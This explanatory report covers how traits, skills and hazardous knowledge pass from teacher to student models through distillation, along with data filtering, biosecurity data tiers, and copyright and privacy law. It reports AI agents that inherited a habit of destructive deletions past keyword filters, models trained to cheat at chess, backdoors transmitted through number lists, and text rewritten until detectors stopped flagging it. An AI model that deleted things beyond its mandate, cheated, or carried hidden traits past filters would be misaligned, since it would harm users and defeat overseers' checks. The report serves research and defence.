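G = log P(r | trait prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt)

The average G of lists that the teacher writes under the trait prompt cannot be negative, though a single list's G can be. At the start of training, a list's G correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far that list would move the student towards the trait. But when the researchers sorted the lists into ten groups by G and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average G and the total movement was 0.77 to 0.85. The influence builds up from many examples that are almost harmless individually, which helps explain why reading them reveals nothing.

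Their defence adds a penalty when the student moves too far along the trait's direction. In Qwen, it cut malicious answers from 29.55 to 6.45 percent and owl answers from 30.7 to 1.7 percent, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. A developer can apply it without the rival's cooperation, but the developer must know which trait to look for.

### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. The narrow dimension they share, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can use. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights directly.

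In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. Qwen normally named wolves in 8.9 percent of answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, it did so in 20.8 percent at rank 8, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. The effect vanished under full fine-tuning. The rank 32 rate also fell to 12.9 percent when the researchers tested the student without the default system prompt used in training. Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

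Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that a company cannot count on avoiding the problem by fine-tuning all the weights. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need a much larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared and the lowest ranks passed on the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87 percent of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student 3 percent. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

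Higher-rank students picked up less of the trait from forty passes over the same 10,000 lists than from two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small collection, while a large one favours a simpler solution, which may be to adopt the teacher's trait. They chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each case, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what a developer would see by accident.

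The title of Nief's paper is therefore too strong, but full fine-tuning does need far more data. Morgulis and Hewitt also transferred traits under full fine-tuning, using their steered teachers and only 10,000 lists. An auditor can't judge a synthetic dataset from its contents alone, because the same file may be nearly harmless under one training method and pass on a trait strongly under another.

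### Distilling a different company's model

A company that can reach its rival's model only through a chatbot or a paid interface has no copy of the weights, so its student normally starts from a different base model. Liu and colleagues tested teachers and students with different base models under favourable conditions. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number lists, and the student trained on the 10,000 that the teacher rated most characteristic of the trait. The table gives the percentage of answers that named owls.

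| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Untrained Qwen and Llama named owls about 1 percent of the time, so these students learned little or nothing from a teacher of another family. The contrast was sharper for malicious answers, at least in Qwen, which gave them 45.2 percent of the time with a Qwen teacher and less than 0.5 percent of the time with either of the other teachers.

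This makes hidden traits a smaller worry for a company copying a rival's separately trained model than for one training on its own earlier models' output. The risk returns if the company and its rival both built on the same open model, or if a developer fine-tunes Qwen on a public dataset generated by another Qwen model. The abstract of the Nature paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, also allows for base models that are only "behaviourally matched", so models with different names could still pass on traits.

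Ordinary text can carry a preference between model families in another way. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model that favored a target, such as the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. A second language model, given the target, then removed every answer in which it detected even a subtle sign of it. Students built on a different base model still picked up the preference. Later investigators found faint traces of meaning in the remaining answers, and people and language models could often spot them. The students were imitating content that the filter had missed, and training on a rival's prose gives a model many chances to do the same.

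A teacher model can pass on a trait without writing any of the training data. In a method called logit-linear selection, a model with a hidden preference selects examples from an existing collection of preferred and rejected answers, and a student trained on those examples acquires the preference. A data declaration that names the original collection would be accurate but would omit the model that selected the examples.

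### An agent that learned to delete things

Experiments with numbers and favourite animals don't closely resemble commercial distillation, where developers increasingly train on records of agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by opening or deleting files. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether a dangerous habit could still pass to a new model through such records after filtering.

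They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing records or generating reports. A filter removed every plan that contained one of 25 patterns like "delet", "purg" or "wipe", or that named a destructive tool. They trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans, then tested it on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the agent could delete something or take a milder step such as archiving it.

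The researchers first recorded which kind of action the agents chose, then let them act in a simulated environment where they could investigate beforehand. They also trained control students, one from a teacher that had learned random harmless tasks and another from a teacher that had learned the same 150 tasks with reversible tools instead of destructive ones.

| Model | Chose a destructive action first | Simulated episodes that ended in destruction |
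|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-tool teacher | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the first result did not come from the teacher's habit. The fine-tuned teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and students that copied this style sometimes picked a destructive action. The simulated episodes are better evidence because the controls stayed much closer to the original model in them. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the three training runs in the first test gave 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent. Explicit instructions not to destroy anything still worked in nearly all cases.

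Dang and colleagues then had a language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one plan out of 1,200, and training on the rest passed on the habit as before. They suspect that the original filter may have helped pass on the habit. It had discarded 39 to 84 percent of the deletion teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', so the choice of remaining tasks may have reflected the habit even though each plan was harmless. This can't be the full explanation, because larger models passed on the habit even when the filter kept most of their data.

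The same paper contains the best hint that such a habit can cross between model families. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destructive actions first in 25.5 percent of trials, compared with 16.2 percent for the original Qwen. But one of its three runs was at 3.6 percent, well below the original, and the control students were all Llama models, so copied style could explain the difference. In a smaller test of only 20 shell-command tasks, a Qwen student chose the Llama teacher's preferred command first in 45 percent of cases, up from zero. A developer distilling a rival's agent has reason to test the student's behaviour on ambiguous tasks, even after filtering the training data by keyword.

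### Skills and facts

Nearly all of these results concern dispositions, meaning what a model prefers or tends to do, but most prohibitions on training data are about what a model knows. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than a disposition can pass through unrelated data, again mainly between models with the same base.

The researchers trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, then had it answer ordinary requests unrelated to counting or spelling. A student trained on the text of its answers improved its counting score from 27.3 to 44.1 percent, and to 59.8 percent when LoRA changed only part of each network. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6 percent. Nemotron, a student with a different base, scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control. The researchers also passed on a tendency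 to cheat at computer chess, using number lists with the teacher's probabilities attached. Students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. With 4.5 million number lists, the researchers passed on a backdoor through text alone, so backdoors may have failed to pass through text in the earlier experiments partly because there was so little text.

The student could already count letters weakly, so Dubiński and colleagues also tested a new task. They generated a small random neural network and used 50,000 examples to teach the teacher to predict the network's outputs, which a model could not guess from general ability. When a student received the teacher's 32 highest next-word probabilities on unrelated text, its predictions explained 38 percent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher and 27 percent for a simple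 linear formula. A student that received only the text explained none of the variation, though it did learn to answer in the task's format of four whole numbers.

Morgulis and Hewitt came closest to showing a fact pass through unrelated text. Students trained on their number lists gave a higher probability to specific false statements, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", though the probability stayed low. Each teacher's steering vector had been built to produce one such sentence. Nothing comparable steers a teacher trained on a freezer manual and trillions of other words towards the manual's line about the door gasket, and none of these experiments shows such a detail reaching a student through text on another subject.

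## Dangerous knowledge removed from training data and returned by a teacher

A paper on what makes a virus spread more easily can help both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to build a weapon, so some developers leave such papers out of their training data. This doesn't keep the knowledge out of a model that learns the same facts from a teacher model's answers.

Developers can instead let a model learn everything and control what it says. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, and they screen requests and answers with programs called classifiers. These measures leave the knowledge in the model, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out, so a determined attacker may still extract it. The measures are weakest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change.

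Most leading AI companies do at least basic filtering of training data for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Outsiders can't tell how well it works. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that several developers mentioned filtering but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

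### How well filtering works

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens per model, and varied how they filtered the data. Their filter searched for terms typical of papers on hazardous biology. The strict version discarded every document with at least two such terms, or 8.42 percent of the main collection. For the last stage of training, a milder version also used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

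To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of background knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on this version, and the researchers saw no loss on unrelated subjects.

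They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50, assuming suitable text is available. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get than the computing, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

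Later work has made filtering more effective, at least for medical knowledge, which researchers use as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford let their models read documents but learn nothing from the tokens that a classifier had marked as medical. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computation to match their largest filtered model on medical text, compared with about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents instead. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training against medical text during pretraining. At one billion weights, their model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model that had only been filtered to catch up with an unfiltered one.

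The results for specialised biology models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others, though most of the loss came from a single family, the retroviruses. Training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model.

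Filtering therefore protects best when the removed data is hard to find. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) likewise notes that other people can fine-tune a filtered model on data that is still on the web. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so developers who leave out viral data have to guess.

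### Tiers for biological data

Pannu is one of the researchers who want to control pathogen data before AI developers get it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) sorts the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything else, which is nearly all biological data | Anyone |
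| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users under managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Users with approval for the specific use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural form | Users who have passed advance screening |

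At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they bring in their code and can take out only checked results. They could not export the weights of a model trained there on highly hazardous data. This would close one route for laundering, because the model that could serve as a teacher would stay inside with the data. The checks on results would also have to cover whatever the model generates. The proposal already treats some synthetic data like measurements, since level 1 includes protein structures predicted by a model from a sequence.

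The restrictions would apply only to new data, so a model that has already learned from published virus research could still act as a teacher. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, could cover some of these models, since it would base access to a tool on its risk and the user's legitimacy. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that a model needs data closely related to a dangerous capability to acquire it. They say they would have to revise the levels if models turned out to generalise well enough from plain sequences.

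Access restrictions could also delay scientists in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of both frameworks, examines what the levels would have meant early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a major outbreak. That answers most of the objection, although someone would have to make the decision in the first confusing weeks. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in Science, recommends that governments and research funders keep such restrictions narrow and review them regularly.

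### Training a filtered model on an unfiltered model's answers

If the teacher's answers state the removed facts, the student will probably learn them. Fine-tuning on the removed documents restores the knowledge, and there is little reason to expect fine-tuning on a clear restatement to have a very different effect.

But this is also the easiest case to catch, because a filter for hazardous knowledge selects text by subject, regardless of who wrote it or how they worded it. Such a filter was impractical for the freezer manual, but developers who filter hazardous biology accept some loss of lawful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says that a filter inevitably either misses some dangerous text or removes some useful text. The danger is that a developer carefully filters the web pages and then adds a teacher's output without running the same filter on it.

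O'Brien and colleagues came close to testing this by accident. They wanted to teach their filtered models false biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous-biology documents with subtle or obvious errors, then trained the models on the results. The filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test, much as practice with multiple choice raised ARC scores. The rewriting may also have left some true statements in place. In either case, a developer can't assume that a teacher's text is harmless just because the teacher was told to get the facts wrong.

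### Anthropic's claim about distilled models

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which also accuses several Chinese companies of copying Claude, Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities, including biological and cyber ones, even when the collected exchanges "contain little about those subjects". No subject filter would catch such a case. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task, so a student that acquires it gets better at dangerous tasks too.

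The report asserts this without evidence. It doesn't name the student models, say how many exchanges they trained on, or describe the tests and scores. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it makes copying its models look like a security problem as well as a commercial one. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) provides published support for the general idea that outputs from well-protected models can strengthen dangerous capabilities in open ones, though less than harmful data would.

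Anthropic's claim could be true in two ways. The first is that the small amount of hazardous material in the exchanges is enough, in which case a good filter would help. If one exchange in a thousand touches on a dangerous subject, a collection of ten million contains ten thousand such exchanges. Small amounts can matter. Rathi and Radford recall, for example, that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short quotations in English documents.

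The other possibility, which fits Anthropic's explanation better, is that the teacher passes on no hazardous facts. The student may already have learned them in pretraining, or may get them from a document, and distillation makes it better at using them. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a model can use such facts without having memorised them. Their filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Filtering the exchanges would not prevent this, because they would contain no hazardous facts.

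Anthropic also says that its safeguards do not transfer to a model that an unauthorised lab distils from Claude. This is plausible, since a student trained on ordinary coding and reasoning answers sees few refusals to imitate. But developers can transfer safe behaviour deliberately. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small teacher that had learned safe behaviour during pretraining. The student wrote its own answers to safety prompts, and the teacher's next-token probabilities were used to correct it at each position. After the student was later fine-tuned on mathematics, its rate of harmful answers rose by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 for a model that had received only ordinary safety training. A company that covertly copies a commercial model usually doesn't get these probabilities, and it may not want the refusals.

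### When distillation leaves knowledge behind

A student can also copy a teacher's useful behaviour without acquiring knowledge that the teacher retains but no longer shows. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with unlearning, which trains a model to suppress particular knowledge. Unlearning usually hides the knowledge without removing it, so a little fine-tuning brings it back.

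In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean standing in for dangerous knowledge. After suppressing its Korean, they used the model to teach a student that started from random weights. Then they fine-tuned both models on Korean text. The teacher quickly recovered its Korean, while the student learned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The results were similar for arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, though less clear with one of the three unlearning methods.

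This is the reverse of laundering, because an inspector would find Korean throughout the student's training data even though the student learned hardly any. The researchers distilled on the original pretraining text, half of which was Korean, but the student learned to match the teacher's uninformative predictions instead of the actual next words.

The student's starting point made a large difference. The researchers also trained the original bilingual model until its outputs nearly matched those of a model trained only on English. It still relearned Korean far faster than a fresh student trained to match the same outputs. So an auditor who only asks questions could find no difference between a model that never had dangerous knowledge and one that would regain it after a little fine-tuning.

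Training a fresh student costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student starts from these weights:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is a set of random weights, β sets their size, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. At α = 0 the student is the unlearned model, and at α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. A higher α made the suppressed knowledge harder to recover but required more repair. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, using 60 to 80 percent as much computation.

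The evidence for real models is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, the method made WMDP knowledge harder to recover, but the model's score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell by 4.88 percent on average. Lee and colleagues think they distilled too briefly, using text equal to 0.015 percent of the model's original training data. The quality of the teacher also matters. *DUET* (2026) reports that when overly aggressive unlearning had damaged the teacher, distilling all of its behaviour suppressed the unwanted knowledge poorly and also harmed general knowledge.

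Behrens and Zdeborová found that students could recover memorised items they had never seen, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' result. But Lee and colleagues had trained their teachers not to reveal the unwanted knowledge in their outputs. Behrens and Zdeborová's teachers still gave confident answers based on what they had memorised, and the students received the resulting probabilities.

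### What decides the outcome

A model that refuses dangerous questions resembles Lee's teacher on those subjects, because its weights contain the facts but its answers mostly leave them out. Its reasoning, however, shows in almost everything it writes. A student trained on Claude's answers could therefore become much better at reasoning about biology without learning any hazardous fact that Claude refused to give, so the two findings are compatible.

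The table applies this and the earlier results on hidden traits to the main situations. Several entries are inferences because few experiments have tested hazardous knowledge directly.

| What the teacher's outputs contain | Where the student starts | What the student probably gets |
|---|---|---|
| The hazardous facts, in plain words | Any model | The facts, unless a filter removes them |
| Good reasoning on harmless subjects | A model that already knows the facts or can look them up | More ability to use them |
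| Good reasoning on harmless subjects | A filtered model without access to the facts | Better reasoning, but few of the missing facts |
| No sign of the teacher's suppressed knowledge | Random weights | Little or none of that knowledge |
| No sign of the teacher's suppressed knowledge | The model from before the unlearning | Nothing new, but it still has the old knowledge |
| Text on other subjects | The same base model as the teacher | Possibly habits or broad skills; facts seem unlikely |

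The last row would apply if someone fine-tuned a filtered model on the removed documents and then used it to teach another copy of the same filtered model. Dubiński's experiment with a new task suggests that a leak would be more likely if the student saw the teacher's probabilities as well as its text.

The generality of the capability matters as much as the shared base. A fact about one virus comes from a small number of documents, so a developer can remove them and a teacher can decline to repeat the fact. But planning an experiment or finding the error in a calculation draws on much of what a model learns. Anthropic concedes in its post on removing dual-use knowledge that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

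Knowledge gained from a teacher may also fade. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) reports that student models learned about subjects missing from their own training data, but this knowledge was often fragile when they later learned from other teachers. A test right after distillation could therefore overstate what remains in the finished model.

O'Brien and colleagues have published filtered and unfiltered versions of the *Deep Ignorance* models, which researchers could use to test Anthropic's claim directly. They could train both versions on the same harmless answers from a frontier model and compare their scores on WMDP-Bio, with and without a reference text in the prompt. If the filtered student improved only with the text, distillation would have passed on reasoning but not facts. However, these models are weak by current standards, so a failure to improve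 would provide little evidence about the much stronger students that concern Anthropic.

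## How far copyright and privacy rules follow derived material

A filter for hazardous biology works on both the original paper and a teacher model's text, because it checks only the subject. Copyright and privacy rules protect particular works and people, so once a model or a person has rewritten the material, a court or regulator has to decide whether the rules still apply. One way to compare the rules is by how many steps from the original they reach. In the freezer example, company A's model is one step from the manual, the synthetic guides are two steps away and company B's model is three.

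### Adobe Firefly and the Common Pile

Adobe launched its image generator Firefly in March 2023 and sold it as "commercially safe". It had trained the model mainly on Adobe Stock, a marketplace where photographers and artists license their pictures, whereas competitors such as Midjourney had collected images from across the web. A year later, Bloomberg reported that Firefly's training images included pictures that contributors had made with those competitors' generators and uploaded to Adobe Stock (reprinted in The Star as *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images*, 2024). Adobe said these pictures made up about 5 percent of the training images.

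Adobe said that moderators check every picture on Adobe Stock for other people's intellectual property, trademarks, recognisable characters, logos and artists' names. Moderators can spot a famous cartoon character in an image made with Midjourney, but they can't tell whether Midjourney learned to depict rain on a window from the work of photographers who never agreed to it.

In June 2023 an Adobe employee told contributors that the training set for the public version of Firefly would leave out generated images, but by the September release the company had decided to keep them. It disclosed this in two online discussion groups but not in its public statements about how safe Firefly was. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, told Bloomberg that training on generated images probably didn't make Firefly less safe commercially, but that it undermined Adobe's claim to be different from its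 competitors. She thought Adobe had no duty to disclose its training data as long as it didn't mislead consumers. Her comments came before California and the EU began asking developers about synthetic data.

Adobe has continued to consider generative AI content for Firefly training. It lists such content among the material covered by a bonus it paid contributors on 17 September 2026, which was for material considered over the previous year. Contributors cannot opt out. The marketplace's current rules, in Adobe's *Submit generative AI content*, give Midjourney and DALL-E as examples of acceptable tools. Contributors must tick a box to label a generated picture, and they must check that the tool's licence allows them to sell it. Adobe tells them it "can't provide guidance on third-party tool licenses" and has them promise that they hold the necessary rights. In 2024 they did not have to name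 the tool, so Adobe may be unable to identify which generators contributed to Firefly.

Adobe's general Firefly FAQ, updated in November 2026, describes the training data as licensed content, such as Adobe Stock, and public domain content. This may well be accurate, since Adobe Stock does license the generated pictures. But Adobe's licence covers only the last of the three steps between a photographer's work and Firefly: the photograph trains Midjourney's model, the model generates a picture, and the picture trains Firefly.

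*The Common Pile v0.1*, the collection of openly licensed text, has a stricter policy. The collection excludes text generated by language models because it is unsettled whether anyone may openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed works. Applied to images, that policy would have required Adobe to reject the Midjourney pictures even with the contributor's permission.

Even under this policy, some models helped prepare the data. The compilers used OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper to transcribe more than 1.1 million YouTube videos, and classifiers to remove low-quality and offensive pages. A transcript mostly repeats what the speaker said, so Whisper probably adds little from its own training data. The classifiers added no text, but a model that only selects examples can still pass on a preference, as the experiments with logit-linear selection showed. The compilers manually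 checked the licences of the 1,000 largest websites, but a correct licence doesn't show whether a person wrote the page.

Developers could still train a useful model under the strict policy. Two models with 7 billion weights, trained on 1 and 2 trillion tokens from the collection, performed about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size. Qwen3 8B did better, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much leaving out synthetic text hurts performance.

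### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

Adobe and the compilers of the Common Pile set their own policies, but in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* a court had to decide how far copyright follows rewritten material, in this case material rewritten by people. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a court opinion. The opinions themselves are free for anyone to use. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from opinions. According to Barry Sookman's *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross* (2025), Ross asked for a licence to Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because they were competitors.

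Ross then hired a company called LegalEase to produce training material. The appeal court's opinion, by Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes the process:

1. A drafter working for LegalEase or its subcontractor used a Westlaw headnote to frame a legal question.
2. The drafter added four to six passages from court opinions and labelled each as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
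3. LegalEase supplied about 25,000 of these memos, which then served, in machine-readable form, as training data for Ross's model.

The drafters' guide told them not to simply copy and paste the headnotes, as Sookman also notes. The headnotes were two steps from the model, and customers never saw them because Ross's finished product showed only passages from public opinions.

In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas largely declined to decide the case without a trial, but in February 2025 he ruled mostly for Thomson Reuters. He compared each of 2,830 headnotes with the matching memo question and court opinion. For 2,243 of them, he found the question so close to the headnote and so unlike the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He also rejected fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, because Ross had not used the headnotes transformatively and had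 built a competing product. The law firm Jenner & Block's client alert *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* calls this the first US ruling on fair use of AI training data.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross then asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question". If they decline, the ruling stands unless the Supreme Court takes the case. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) also argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. A headnote that restates a rule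 of law in one sentence is a natural candidate for that doctrine.

The Ross case does not decide whether laundering is unlawful in general. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that the drafters had copied the headnotes or that it was responsible for what they did, so the judges did not have to consider a developer who buys a dataset from an independent seller and does not know what the seller copied.

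The 2025 comparison also depended on wording. The other 587 headnotes did not meet Bibas's standard, even though the same drafters had worked on the same project. A language model could probably have worded many more questions so that they did not meet it either. Yang and colleagues similarly had a model rewrite benchmark questions until an overlap detector stopped flagging them. The comparison also did not cover the "great" labels, which often repeated a Westlaw editor's judgment about which passage supports which point of law. Ross's model may have learned as much from those labels as from the questions.

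A developer who distilled Ross's search engine would be further removed from the headnotes than Ross was. The developer would collect questions from users and passages from public opinions, and would probably hold nothing that resembles a headnote. In the invented freezer case, the publisher would likewise have to find the manual's wording in company A's guides. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so company B can use the line about the swollen door gasket.

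The lawyers in *Ross* also argued over older software cases, in which one company copies another's program as a step towards a product that does not infringe. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence* reports a long exchange at the June 2026 hearing about whether Ross's intermediate copying had been "necessary" in the sense used in those cases. If courts generally allowed intermediate copies that leave no trace in the product, they would allow most of what this kind of laundering involves.

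Copyright can reach much further when the text itself survives each step. In February 2026 the author Arthur Kleiner sued Adobe over SlimLM, a family of small language models. In the complaint, *Kleiner v Adobe* (2026), he alleges that Adobe trained them on SlimPajama, a cleaned-up copy of the RedPajama dataset, which contained Books3, a collection of hundreds of thousands of books gathered without the authors' consent. If the allegation is right, the four steps between the books and the models may not help Adobe much, because whole books could still be in the files.

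### Orders to delete models

A privacy regulator can act against a model because of the data used to train it, without showing that anything in the model resembles that data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and developed face recognition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, charged it with misleading users about its privacy practices. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021) describes the final order of 6 May 2021 as a significant development because Everalbum had to destroy models as well as data.

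The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete "Affected Work Product," defined as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" that the company had collected from users of its app. Biometric information includes pictures of a person's face. Everalbum had ninety days to delete these models and algorithms and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

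The agency had used a similar remedy before. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had gathered information through a Facebook app, covered algorithms and anything else that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. But its settlements with Google for $170 million and Facebook for $5 billion had not required either company to give up its algorithms. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order an "important course correction" after those settlements, according to the JOLT Digest.

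Neither order mentions distillation, so it is unclear whether the wording covers it. Suppose Everalbum had lawfully bought other photos, used its old model to label the faces, trained a student model on the labelled photos and then deleted the old model. The agency could argue that the student was "developed in part using" the users' pictures, because the labels would not exist without them. Everalbum could answer that the student was not trained on any user's picture.

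Another definition in the same order helps Everalbum somewhat. It describes a face embedding (a list of numbers that represents a face) as data "derived in whole or in part from an image". The drafters could have written "derived" for models too, but they chose "using". The Cambridge Analytica wording would help the agency more, because the labels do originate partly from the users' pictures. A judge would probably have little sympathy for a company that built the student to escape the order, but the text doesn't settle the question.

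| Student | Would the Everalbum order reach it? |
|---|---|
| Everalbum trains it on users' photos with the old model's labels | Yes, because it uses the photos directly |
| Everalbum trains it on other photos with the old model's labels | Arguable |
| A partner trains it on such labels to help Everalbum, knowing of the order | Arguable, but the order does bind the partner |
| An unconnected company trains it on labels it bought earlier | No |

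The last row follows from whom the order binds: Everalbum, its successors, its staff and agents, and anyone who works in concert with them and has actual notice of the order. Everalbum had to give copies of the order to managers, staff with relevant responsibilities and any successor business, but not to customers, so a customer who had trained a model on Everalbum's outputs might never have heard of the case.

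These orders are also negotiated settlements. Everalbum agreed to the terms without admitting or denying the allegations and gave up its right to challenge them in court, so the order doesn't establish how a judge would read "in whole or in part" if a company contested it.

### What European regulators ask of a later user

*Opinion 28/2024*, issued in December 2024 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, advises those regulators on models developed with unlawfully processed personal data. It covers an unconnected company that acquires and uses someone else's model, but it does not mention student models.

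Whether privacy rules apply to a model depends largely on whether it still holds personal data. According to the EDPB, information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. A model is not anonymous if someone could extract such information by means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators have to judge this case by case, and a developer's claim of anonymity isn't enough.

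If the model holds personal data, the company that acquired it must be able to show that its own use is lawful. Regulators should consider whether the company made an appropriate check before using the model, covering where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement. The EDPB expects a more thorough check when the risks to the people in the data are greater. Providers of high-risk AI systems must declare that they comply with EU data protection law. Regulators may take this declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive, so the acquiring company can't rely on it alone.

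The original developer's violation can also count against a later user who relies on "legitimate interest". This legal basis requires a company to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, and how the developer got the data affects that balance.

Whether EU data protection law applies to running a model depends on what the model retains rather than how it was made. If the model is truly anonymous, the law no longer applies to running it, and the developer's earlier violation should not affect later use. Regulators can still punish the developer for that violation.

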